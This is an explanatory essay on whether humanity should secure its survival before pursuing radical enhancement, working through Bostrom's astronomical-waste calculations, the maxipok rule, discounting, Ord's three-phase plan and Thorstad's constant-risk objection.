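# Should humanity secure its survival before pursuing radical enhancement and flourishing?

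## What the question is and where it came from

Philosophers who study the long-run future disagree about whether humanity should secure its survival before trying to make life radically better, in part by using technology to change human bodies and minds. Defenders of the survival-first view argue for reducing existential risk first, because humanity could still reach a good future after a delay but could never recover one it had lost. The dispute is partly about ethics, because it depends on how much the lives of future people count, and partly about macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect humanity's prospects over very long periods.

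### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk roughly as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One of his examples is a virus that a tyrant or terrorist engineers to combine long latency with high mortality. In another, people survive, but a world government uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt and permanently stops technological development. A conventional world war doesn't qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

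Equating existential catastrophe with extinction creates two problems. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out too early. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, considers a case in which *Homo sapiens* evolves over millions of years into a species that is better by any uncontroversial standard. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, yet the outcome looks desirable. Radical enhancement could have the same effect much faster, so anyone who counts the end of the species as a catastrophe condemns the most ambitious forms of enhancement by definition.

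Radical enhancement means using technology to extend lifespan, intelligence, mood or moral capacity far beyond the present human range, for example by halting ageing. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) observes that curing all heart disease and cancer would add only six or seven years to life expectancy, far less than a treatment that stopped ageing might add. He uses "posthuman" for beings with vastly greater capacities than present humans have.

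Flourishing is how good the future is, given that humanity survives. Two futures could have the same length and population, but people in one might suffer as much pain as they do now, while medicine has removed nearly all pain in the other. Humanity survives in both but flourishes far more in the second. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord cites anaesthetics and painkillers as early steps towards such a future, and he takes the best moments of present lives as a hint of what ordinary days could be like. Enhancement is one of several routes to flourishing. Fairer institutions would also make the future better, without altering anyone's biology.

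### An argument among advocates of enhancement

The question arose within transhumanism, a loose movement whose members hope to overcome human biological limits through technology. Bostrom wrote "Transhumanist Values" to say what the movement should care about, and he identifies its core value as the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living. Chimpanzees lack the mental capacity to understand what a human life is like, and humans may be equally unable to understand posthuman lives, so there may be very great goods that nobody can yet appreciate. Bostrom says that exploring them requires global security, technological progress and wide access.

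Bostrom calls global security "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the three, because nobody can explore posthuman life if humanity goes extinct or permanently destroys its potential to develop. This argument puts survival first because enhancement depends on it, so a reader who cared nothing for posthuman life would need another reason to do so. Bostrom is also a little unclear about how strict the requirement is. He writes that humanity must avoid existential catastrophe at any cost, but just before that he asks only that the exploration go ahead without "unacceptable" existential risks, which suggests that some risks would be acceptable.

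Bostrom wants everybody to have the chance to become posthuman, and this goal of wide access favours speed. To defend it, he imagines someone painlessly killing the whole present population and replacing it with six billion similar people. That would be a terrible wrong, because human beings are not disposable. For a similar reason, he thinks it isn't good enough for a later population to enjoy enhancement while the present one dies without it. About 150,000 people die every day, which is a reason to move as fast as possible, other things being equal. Bostrom ranks safety above speed, but he doesn't say how much added risk would be acceptable for the lives that speed would save.

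Bostrom was working on both papers at about the same time, since his 2002 paper on existential risks cites "Transhumanist Values" as a 2001 manuscript. The overlap shows in the 2002 paper's four classes of existential risk, three of which he defines by reference to posthumanity. The exception is a "bang", which is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthuman life. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives in a form that covers only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly loses what people value.

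If humanity stayed as it is for a million years and then died out peacefully, never having developed further, Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe. For anyone who accepts his classification, "survival" in the survival-first ordering must therefore include preserving the possibility of a much better life, not just continuing to exist. Someone who is content with the present human condition has no reason to accept this, and would draw the line between survival and flourishing elsewhere.

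Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This was a subjective judgement and wasn't derived from a model. He argued that most of the risk comes from advanced technology, since humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. But giving up technology wouldn't remove the danger, because he counted a permanent technological standstill as a kind of existential disaster, which he called a "crunch".

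Bostrom's answer to this bind was differential technological development, which meant slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that reduce risk. He thinks governments probably can't prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and commercially attractive, and for something like a self-replicating robot that feeds on organic matter, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He therefore argues that they should try to have vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons spread, and defences against hostile nanotechnology before many independent powers acquire the means to attack with it. He may be too pessimistic about bans, since commercial appeal depends partly on law and public opinion, which can turn against a product. His advice about sequence would still hold in that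 case, and bans would be another way to follow it.

Bostrom includes intelligence augmentation, a form of enhancement, among the technologies to speed up. He thinks that it, information technology and surveillance have wide potential to reduce risk, and he sees a strong initial case for pursuing all three vigorously. He concedes in a note that smarter people can also be better at doing evil. He makes a similar case for developing superintelligence early. He argues that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point whatever the order, and that an early superintelligence could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, while early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The paper therefore separates securing survival from pursuing enhancement less sharply than the survival-first ordering suggests.

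### The survival-first argument

The argument for the ordering needs five premises:

1. Extinction is irreversible, and so is any other existential catastrophe.
2. Delay is recoverable: a radically better life that humanity postpones can still come later.
3. Human action can change the level of existential risk.
4. Safety and enhancement compete for time or resources.
5. Lost futures count morally, including the lives of people who would never exist if humanity died out.

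If all five hold, humanity has reason to reduce existential risk first and pursue radical enhancement and flourishing afterwards. Each has critics, or at least a case that casts doubt on it.

Hardly anyone disputes that extinction is irreversible. Bostrom argues that we therefore can't learn to handle this danger by trial and error, as we usually do, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. But irreversibility alone doesn't show that avoiding extinction justifies a delay, since a small chance of a permanent loss might matter less than a large and certain postponement. To compare the two, philosophers use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An act with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so on this measure it is better than an act that saves 50 for certain. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom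 (2003) applies this method to the whole future and concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Delay is recoverable only if the good things humanity postpones are still available later. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi address this condition most directly, arguing that some choices about flourishing cannot wait. Their concern is lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. If lock-in is coming soon, a generation that attends only to survival may leave others to determine how good the future can be.

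A simpler objection is that a person who dies during the delay recovers nothing. Bostrom recognized in 2002 that if a desirable future must contain many of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would count as a major existential risk, unless life extension kept those people alive or they were frozen after death and later revived. He added in a note that the current death rate would then be part of a disaster already under way. He left open whether to define "desirable" that way.

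Whether human action can change the level of existential risk depends on what "level" means. It can mean the hazard rate, which is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, or the cumulative risk, which is the hazard rate added up over time. If the cumulative risk is *H*, the chance of survival is e^(−*H*). At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and the chance approaches zero as time goes on. If the rate starts at 0.1% a year but falls steadily, halving every century, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 0.14, and the chance of long-term survival is about 87%.

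The value of safety work differs greatly between the two hazard paths. At a constant annual risk of 0.1%, humanity can expect to last about a thousand years, and removing this year's risk adds only about one year. On the falling path, if a surviving humanity would last a billion years, removing the same 0.1% adds roughly 870,000 years in expectation. The survival-first argument therefore gets most of its force from the hope of a time of perils, a temporary period of high risk followed by lasting safety. Carrying out Ord's plan would test that hope, because its first phase is to reach existential security, a condition in which risk is low and stays low. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner test it differently, by asking when faster progress would lower cumulative risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by Matt Clancy, describes an earlier model of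 Aschenbrenner's, from 2020, in which growth can raise the risk in each year and still reduce the overall risk, because a richer society starts spending heavily on safety sooner.

That result also casts doubt on the premise that safety and enhancement compete. They clearly compete for some resources, such as the time of talented biologists. But if growth or enhancement makes humanity safer, putting safety first may require more growth or enhancement. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu give the clearest example, because they treat moral enhancement as a means of survival and want it to come before cognitive enhancement.

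Waiting can also be dangerous in itself. A state risk accrues for as long as a condition lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. A transition risk, or step risk, is a one-off risk that people take when they introduce a new technology, and it doesn't generally grow the longer they wait. The entry infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks and man-made risks, which are much larger, tend to be transition risks. The inference is loose, because nuclear arsenals are man-made but threaten humanity for as long as governments keep them.

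A small example shows how the two kinds of risk can decide the order. Suppose humanity faces a state risk of 1% per decade, and a new technology would end that risk but carry a one-time 5% risk of catastrophe. Going ahead at once gives a 95% chance of survival. Waiting thirty years adds about 3% in state risk. If people use those years to cut the transition risk to 1%, their overall chance of survival is 96%, so waiting is better. If they cut it only to 3%, the chance is 94%, so going ahead at once would have been safer. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judges in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that the risks of remaining without AI are low compared with the risk of introducing it, and this is a big part of why he thinks fast progress in computer hardware is undesirable. Clancy asks a related question about science as a whole, whether pausing it for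 a year would do more good than harm.

Two families of ethical views disagree about the premise that lost futures count morally. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. On a person-affecting view, our acts matter for how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. Suppose a policy makes no difference to anyone now alive but leads to eight billion extra people living good lives in a later century. The total view counts this as an enormous gain, while a person-affecting view counts it as no gain. Extinction is still terrible on a person-affecting view, since it kills everyone alive, but the loss is finite and one can weigh it against the deaths that faster progress might prevent. Bostrom himself makes that comparison in a 2026 argument about what people now alive lose through delay. The economist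 Charles Jones asks a related question about how much extinction risk the benefits of growth could justify.

### Importance, order and halting

People who discuss the survival-first ordering often confuse it with a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim is that reducing existential risk matters more than enhancement. Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, is a claim of this sort. But one goal can matter more than another without having to come first. A family may think smoke alarms far more important than a new kitchen and still have both installed in the same week, because the alarms are cheap and different people do the work. The more important goal also isn't always the best use of additional effort. If the best safety projects already have all the people they can use, another researcher may do more good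 working on ageing, even if safety matters more.

The importance of survival justifies putting it first only if we can recover from delaying enhancement and flourishing, and if the two pursuits compete. Ord holds a version of the view that survival should come first. He told Fitch that the central task of the present is to achieve existential security, and he leaves the question of whether humans should greatly alter their bodies and ways of being for a later period of reflection. He objects that society pushes its best people into developing new technologies and puts little emphasis on managing the results, but he doesn't think these technologies are bad on balance, and says that his book *The Precipice* doesn't claim they are.

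The stronger claim is that humanity should halt enhancement until it is safe. Humanity can postpone a goal while still letting people pursue it, but a halt requires someone to stop them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* similarly distinguishes between slowing science down and directing effort towards goals other than accelerating it. A halt is also hard to reconcile with the arguments that gave rise to the ordering. Bostrom made technological progress a condition of the transhumanist project alongside global security, and a permanent halt would be one of the existential catastrophes in his 2002 classification. Anyone who proposes a temporary halt instead has to show that the preparation it allows will lower the transition risks by more than the state risks add during the wait.

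## Bostrom's 2003 argument: one percentage point of survival against ten million years of delay

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom starts with a loss that seems to count against putting survival first. Stars give off energy that a spacefaring civilisation could use to support an enormous number of people with good lives. Every year before humanity reaches those stars, more of this energy is wasted. He estimates how many lives humanity loses to this delay, then asks whether the loss is a reason to hurry.

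### Counting the lives

Bostrom calculates the lives lost through delay for the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has roughly 10^13 stars. On one estimate, a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could use a star's energy to run computers that perform 10^42 operations per second, so all the stars together would supply 10^55. Simulating a human brain would take about 10^17 operations per second, and Bostrom thinks simulating the person's surroundings would add little. Dividing 10^55 by 10^17 gives 10^38 simulated people alive at once. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10^29 lives per second.

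For readers who doubt that a simulated mind could be a person, Bostrom offers a second estimate, which assumes that an average star supports ten billion biological humans. The supercluster then holds 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay loses over ten trillion (10^13) potential lives. He also mentions a much higher estimate by the astronomer Milan Cirkovic, of at least 10^46 lives per century of delay, but sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could make productive use of all the entropy now going to waste.

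These figures seem to give us an overwhelming reason to hurry. Bringing colonisation forward by a single second would add at least ten trillion lives, and no ordinary charity could do as much good. Bostrom points out that the argument doesn't apply only to utilitarians. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty would have the same reason to hurry, as long as she doesn't give a person's good less weight because many others enjoy it too or because that person lives later.

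### Why Bostrom draws the opposite lesson

The argument for haste leaves out the chance that humanity never colonises space. A delay takes some years from a very long future, while an existential catastrophe destroys nearly all of it. Bostrom observes that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could realistically change the date of colonisation only by years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, and that a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

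Bostrom doesn't spell out the arithmetic. If 10^23 biological humans are alive at a time and each lives for a century, each year of delay means 10^21 fewer lives. Over a billion years, the same population adds up to 10^30 lives, so one extra percentage point of survival adds 10^28 expected lives. Dividing 10^28 by 10^21 gives 10^7, or ten million years of delay. A future of several billion years would justify a proportionally longer delay.

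The result is the same if the population is simulated. Each year of delay then loses 10^36 lives, a billion years contain 10^45, and one per cent of that again equals the loss from ten million years of delay. Because the population cancels out, the comparison depends on how long humanity's future would be, not on the most speculative part of the paper, the computing power of stars.

The argument also extends to radical enhancement, which the 2003 paper touches on only in passing. Suppose humanity never leaves Earth, lasts a billion years, and could use enhancement to make every life a hundred times better. Postponing enhancement by a century would lose at most one century of those better lives out of ten million. If enhancement made lives a thousand times better, the lost century would matter more, but the rest of the future would matter more in the same proportion. So the promise of an extremely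 good life isn't by itself a reason to take risks to reach it sooner.

Estimates of how long humanity might last differ enormously. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Greaves and MacAskill, gives over 200,000 years if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, a further billion years if it lasts until Earth becomes uninhabitable, and trillions of years if it lasts until ordinary star formation ends. At a constant existential risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last only about a thousand years. The table shows the trade-off for each estimate, assuming that every year has equal value once the good future begins and ignoring small corrections for the remaining risk.

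| Length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point of survival | Gain in survival that repays one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 200,000 years | 2,000 years | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 trillion years | 10 billion years | 1 in 1 trillion |

Even if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, it has time for centuries of caution. Delay causes a large loss only in the first row, but readers who doubt that safety gains last should give that row serious weight. Ord's plan for existential security has to answer that doubt.

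### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Delay also reduces the number of galaxies humanity could reach. Space is expanding, and on the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up, so even a ship travelling at almost the speed of light can reach fewer galaxies if it leaves later. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that humanity can now affect only what lies within 16.5 billion light years. That region contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe, and it keeps shrinking. In about 150 billion years, no ship leaving the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies, will be able to reach the next group.

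Entire galaxies pass beyond humanity's reach every year, but Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that the relative loss is what matters, and he puts it at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a century's delay loses one part in fifty million, and a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival would make up for about fifty million years of delay. Adding this loss to the one Bostrom counts, for a future of a billion years, reduces his ten million years to about eight million. The calculation could change if the standard model of cosmology is wrong, and Ord says that some evidence casts doubt on it.

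Both estimates leave out competitors. Suppose another civilisation is expanding towards us at nearly the speed of light from a billion light years away, and each side keeps whatever it reaches first. If humanity leaves a year late, the two meet half a light year closer to Earth, and humanity loses about one part in 330 million of the volume it would have settled. One percentage point of survival is then worth about 3.3 million years of delay. Neighbours would have to be far closer than this to justify haste. Some of humanity's loss also wouldn't be a loss to the world if the neighbours used the galaxies well.

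Waiting might even help a civilisation that has already secured its resources. In a 2016 paper, Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic point out that the energy needed for a computation is proportional to temperature, and that the universe is cooling. A civilisation that mainly wanted to compute could gather matter and energy early, then wait for a colder era and do far more computation with them. On that view, delay wastes only the resources that a late civilisation fails to secure.

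### When faster progress is a loss

In the arguments so far, delay causes a small but real loss. Ord shows in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that humanity can also gain from waiting. He imagines a graph of the value humanity produces at each moment, where the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Advancing progress by a year shifts the whole curve a year to the left. Whether this helps depends on what happens at the far end of the curve.

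As a toy example, suppose humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, for a total of 15. If it advances by one year and the end date stays fixed, it skips the worst year and gains a better one at the end, so its years are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. If the end also comes a year sooner, it loses the first year without gaining another, which leaves 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14.

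In Ord's general version, v0 is the value per year now, vτ is the value per year at the end, and δt is the length of the advance. If the end is fixed, a small advance adds about (vτ − v0)δt. If the end comes earlier too, the advance adds about −v0δt, which is a loss as long as present life is worth having. Neither formula contains the total length of the future, but the value of raising the chance of survival does grow with that length. In Ord's example, raising that chance from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%.

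Ord returns to the second case in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. He compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener reaches the great songs sooner but hears one good song fewer. Faster progress doesn't change the end date if the Sun or an asteroid sets it, but brings the end date closer if humanity destroys itself with some future invention, exhausts its resources too early, or is brought down by accumulated bureaucracy. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he doesn't claim that progress is bad. He objects that the usual case for speeding up progress assumes an endless future and so leaves out the end date.

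Advancing progress can be worthwhile even if the end date of the future probably isn't fixed. Suppose the final year of a safe future would be worth a thousand times as much as this one, and there is a 1% chance that the end date is fixed. A one-year advance would then give up this year's one unit of value for an expected gain of ten. But it would no longer be worthwhile if reaching dangerous technology with less preparation raised the chance of catastrophe even slightly. In a billion-year future, an increase of one in a hundred million would outweigh the benefit of arriving a year early.

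Ord does describe ways speed could rival safety. Humanity might permanently speed up progress, doing in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, and the value of this can grow with the length of the future. But if the good future levels off at a long plateau, its last years are no better than its average ones, and faster progress adds almost nothing. Many advances that seem to speed up progress would also have happened anyway. Agriculture arose independently in at least five places, so the first farmers probably brought it forward without changing the long-run pace of progress.

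Endless exponential growth would be a bigger problem for Bostrom's argument. If value per year grew by 2% a year until the end, advancing progress by one year would make every later year 2% better, which beats raising survival from 80% to 81%. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for that long. He thinks physical limits suggest something closer to cubic growth, as humanity spreads in a sphere and each new place adds its own stream of value. Under cubic growth, advancing progress by one year increases the total value of a billion-year future by about four parts in a billion, so one percentage point of survival still justifies a delay of roughly two and a half million years.

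### From the calculation to maxipok

In 2003 Bostrom simplified the utilitarian instruction to maximise expected value into one to minimise existential risk. His 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", turns this into the maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. To see why this might work, suppose that futures with an existential catastrophe are worth almost nothing compared with all other futures, which are each worth the same very large amount V. If the chance of an OK outcome is p, the expected value of the future is about p × V. When people can affect p but have little lasting influence on V, the action with the highest p also has the highest expected value.

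Bostrom accepts that there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. Maxipok's weak point is its assumption about V, the value of the future if we survive. Raising V by 1% does as much good as raising p, the probability of survival, by 1% of its present level. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue against maxipok because they think some choices could permanently change V. Ord agrees that a lasting proportional improvement in V would be as valuable as an equal proportional increase in p. But he thinks such improvements are harder to find, because later generations would have made most of them anyway, whereas nobody can later undo an extinction.

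The 2013 paper also revises Bostrom's earlier list of catastrophes. It replaces the concept of posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning that humanity has come close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve. One class of existential catastrophe is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Its progress might level off, or it might collapse and never recover. In another class, flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of what maturity made possible.

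On the total view, Bostrom's 2003 figures put a peaceful, stagnant world in the same category as extinction. If humanity stayed on Earth for as long as it could have occupied the supercluster, it would use one star out of ten trillion and lose nearly as much value as if it had died out, even if everyone on Earth lived well. Someone who thinks that a larger population adds little value would reject that comparison and see far less difference between a stable Earth and a settled supercluster.

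Counting stagnation as a catastrophe limits how long humanity may postpone enhancement. A ten-million-year delay is acceptable in Bostrom's calculation only because the good future still follows it. Suppose each year of postponement had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming permanent, perhaps because the institutions enforcing it became impossible to remove. Each year would then lose a thousand times as much expected value as a year's temporary delay in a billion-year future, and one percentage point of survival would justify only about ten thousand years of waiting. If the yearly chance were one in a thousand, it would justify only ten years. On Bostrom's terms, a temporary ban that governments can lift is therefore much safer than a longer one that changes what people are able or willing to do.

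Bostrom is also cautious about what the final goal should be, because people may be badly confused about what is valuable. He recommends preserving humanity's ability to work that out later and to act on what it learns. This supports waiting before making irreversible changes to human nature. It also counts against permanently refusing such changes, since that would also prevent humanity from acting on what it learned.

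### Discounting the future

Economists often discount later benefits, giving them less weight than earlier ones. Bostrom says his conclusion would hold under some discounting, but an ordinary constant rate greatly shortens the delay it justifies. At 1% a year, an endless stream of equally good years is worth only a hundred times the first, so one percentage point of survival justifies about one year of delay. At 3%, it justifies about four months. Justifying ten million years of delay would require a rate of about one part in a billion a year.

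So the argument needs a reason not to discount. Ord concludes that the usual reasons for discounting don't apply. Money received later is often worth less because the recipients will be richer, but the calculation here is about well-being, not money. People may also prefer to have a treat now, but Ord cites experimental evidence that they are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as future generations. He thinks there are strong moral arguments for treating people equally whenever they live. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a person alive today would count for as much as about 22,000 people living a thousand years from now, which is hard to defend.

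The remaining reason to discount benefits in the far future is that humanity may not survive to receive them. Ord accepts this but wants to model the risk explicitly, because a fixed discount rate doesn't let it vary over time or respond to what people do. For anyone who accepts his reply, the dispute about discounting becomes a dispute about the hazard rate, the risk of extinction each year. A constant 1% annual risk of extinction would reduce the expected value of the future as much as a 1% discount rate, so Bostrom's figure of ten million years holds only if the risk falls close to zero.

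### Whether anyone can change the odds

Bostrom writes that even the slightest effect on the probability of colonisation will outweigh any effect on its timing. This is only true if people can tell whether the effect is to raise or lower that probability. Suppose a safety project has a 55% chance of lowering existential risk by one in a million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by one in ten million, which would justify a century of delay if the future lasts a billion years. If the chances were even, the project would not justify any delay, however long the future.

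Speeding up progress is also hard. Ord suggests that advancing all of humanity's progress by a year might take about as much effort as everyone alive exerts in a year. If humanity lasts a million years, that advance would be roughly as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term risks, and he thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable. He gives no detailed estimate of what safety work can achieve, but anyone who disagrees has to believe that a year of humanity's entire effort could not improve its odds of survival by even one in a million.

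In a billion-year future, each year of waiting loses one billionth of the total value through lost starlight. If waiting also exposes humanity to an extra existential risk of one in a million a year, the expected loss from that risk is about a thousand times larger. Someone who accepts the total view should therefore judge a pause mainly by its effect on existential risk. On a person-affecting view, the deaths that occur during the pause matter too.

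### Tiny chances of vast value

A well-known objection to this kind of reasoning is that multiplying by huge numbers makes almost any probability seem important. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom considers a future of at least 10^16 lives, based on a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. With the 10^30 lives of the settled supercluster, even one chance in 10^20 of preventing extinction has an expected value of ten billion lives. Maximising expected value would mean choosing that chance over a project certain to save a billion people. Philosophers call this result fanaticism, and many take it as evidence that maximising expected value is the wrong rule.

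This objection applies less to the comparison in the 2003 paper than to the later figures. The comparison concerns one percentage point, and a group that could cut existential risk from 25%, the lowest figure Bostrom thought reasonable, to 24% wouldn't be acting on a tiny probability. The difficulty arises when a single donor or researcher can change the odds by only one in a hundred million. But a million such people could together reduce the risk by a full percentage point, and if each of them ignored small probabilities, none would act. Voters in large elections face the same problem, and few conclude that nobody should vote.

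That reply works when many small efforts add up. It doesn't help with a one-off project that has one chance in 10^20 of working, or with a future whose vast size is extremely improbable. For such cases, a decision theorist might replace expected value with a more cautious rule.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes one that relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Considered alone, a gamble with a small chance of a huge benefit doesn't dominate a certain, modest benefit, because the certain option gives a better chance of achieving at least something. But the total also includes all the welfare in the universe that people can't affect and whose amount they don't know. If that amount is uncertain enough, both options only slightly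 shift the chance of reaching any given total, and the gamble with the higher expected value can give a better chance of reaching every level.

For this to happen, very large totals must remain fairly probable. *Exceeding Expectations* argues from cosmology that they do. On one prior for the curvature of space, the probability density for the universe's volume, V, falls in proportion to V^(−5/3), so each doubling of V reduces the chance that the universe is larger than V by only about 37%. Evidence could revise this prior, and the method also requires people to count welfare they cannot affect when they choose between options.

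The rule supports many gambles with a higher expected value but doesn't require people to accept all of them. If the chance of success is small enough, the gamble no longer dominates, and a person may reasonably turn it down. That threshold depends on how uncertain the background is, so *Exceeding Expectations* gives no single probability below which a donor could ignore extinction risk.

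## Ord's three-phase plan: safety, then reflection, then humanity's potential

Bostrom's calculation justifies a long delay, but he gives no test for when the delay should end. Ord offers one in *The Precipice*, where he divides humanity's future into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, then spends a long time reflecting on what is worth doing, and finally works to achieve its potential. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six.

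In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord compared the first phase to putting out fires and then fitting alarms and sprinklers. He thinks later generations can decide what the best possible world would be, but only people living now can get humanity through the present dangers.

### What would end each phase

In the first phase, people must get through the dangers they already face, for example by agreeing a treaty that ends a nuclear stand-off. They must also build safeguards against dangers nobody has foreseen, such as an agency that examines each new technology before anyone can misuse it and keeps doing so for centuries. The phase ends when existential risk is low and people have good reason to expect it to stay low. Ord doesn't ask for zero risk, because he thinks it is impossible and that aiming for it might be harmful.

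The long reflection need not end all at once. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces passages in which Ord explains that before each bold, potentially irreversible step, humanity needs enough confidence in the broad shape of its aim, but not an answer to every moral question. It might therefore stop reflecting on one decision while it continues with another. Ord guesses that the major choices deserve centuries or more of reflection. A project such as settling other galaxies could wait longer, since the journey alone would take millions of years. MacAskill has suggested ten thousand years for the long reflection and, in another interview, perhaps a million.

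Ord sets no end point for the third phase, and humanity could still fail in it. People might survive and keep the ability to change course, yet choose badly for millions of years. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he wouldn't call this an existential catastrophe, because no single moment destroys humanity's potential. The first phase could therefore succeed completely and still lead to a poor future, which Ord relies on the reflection phase to prevent.

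Ord's list of steps that should wait for reflection includes genetic improvement of human biology and the freedom to adopt a great variety of new biological forms. He doesn't oppose either. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes his view that fulfilling humanity's potential would probably mean becoming something beyond what we are today. In a 2020 podcast, Ord compared humanity to a caterpillar that may need to become a butterfly, and said he hoped later generations would make that choice deliberately.

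Ord's plan would postpone steps that could lock in a large part of humanity's future, such as heritable changes that spread through the population. It would permit ordinary medicine, and probably a memory-enhancing drug that wears off by morning. A treatment that halts ageing is harder to classify because, although one person can stop taking it, a society whose rulers no longer die may find it very hard to go back.

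Ord doesn't recommend slowing technology down in the meantime. If one country held back, he says, others might develop the technology anyway and create much the same risk, and the few people who worry about the long-term future would annoy everyone else by campaigning against progress. He would rather they worked on improving humanity's wisdom, its ability to make good decisions about its own future. During the first phase, then, laboratories could keep studying ageing and genes. During the second, people would need to refrain from using some of the findings.

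### Why the risk has to keep falling

Even a low risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually if the risk never falls. If the risk per century stays at *r*, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Constant risk per century | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | 1 in 80 million | almost nil | almost nil |
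| 1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | almost nil |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting the risk tenfold makes humanity's future only about ten times longer on average. The last row is roughly Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. So even if humanity removed every danger it has created, it could expect to last only about a million years. The billion-year future in Bostrom's argument would require reducing natural risks as well.

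In Ord's example, existential risk is 1% in the first century and falls by a tenth in each century after that, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. These risks never add up to more than 10%, however many centuries pass, so humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

Humanity could also tolerate a constant risk if it were small enough and the future had an end. At one in a billion per century, the total risk over a billion years would be about 1%. Nobody knows how to bring the risk that low in one step, so Ord proposes getting it down to a low level and then reducing it gradually, as if humanity had a fixed budget of risk for its whole future. He thinks this might not take ever greater effort, because a good institution can lower the risk in many centuries at once and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

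### Thorstad's objection

If the risk doesn't fall, the case for safety work becomes much weaker, and it is weakest for people who think the present danger is great. The philosopher David Thorstad shows this with a simple model in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He assumes that each century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

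*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Reducing the risk from 20% to 0.1% per century raises the value of the future from four times that of one century to nearly a thousand times.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If humanity does survive it, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives the gain:

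*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

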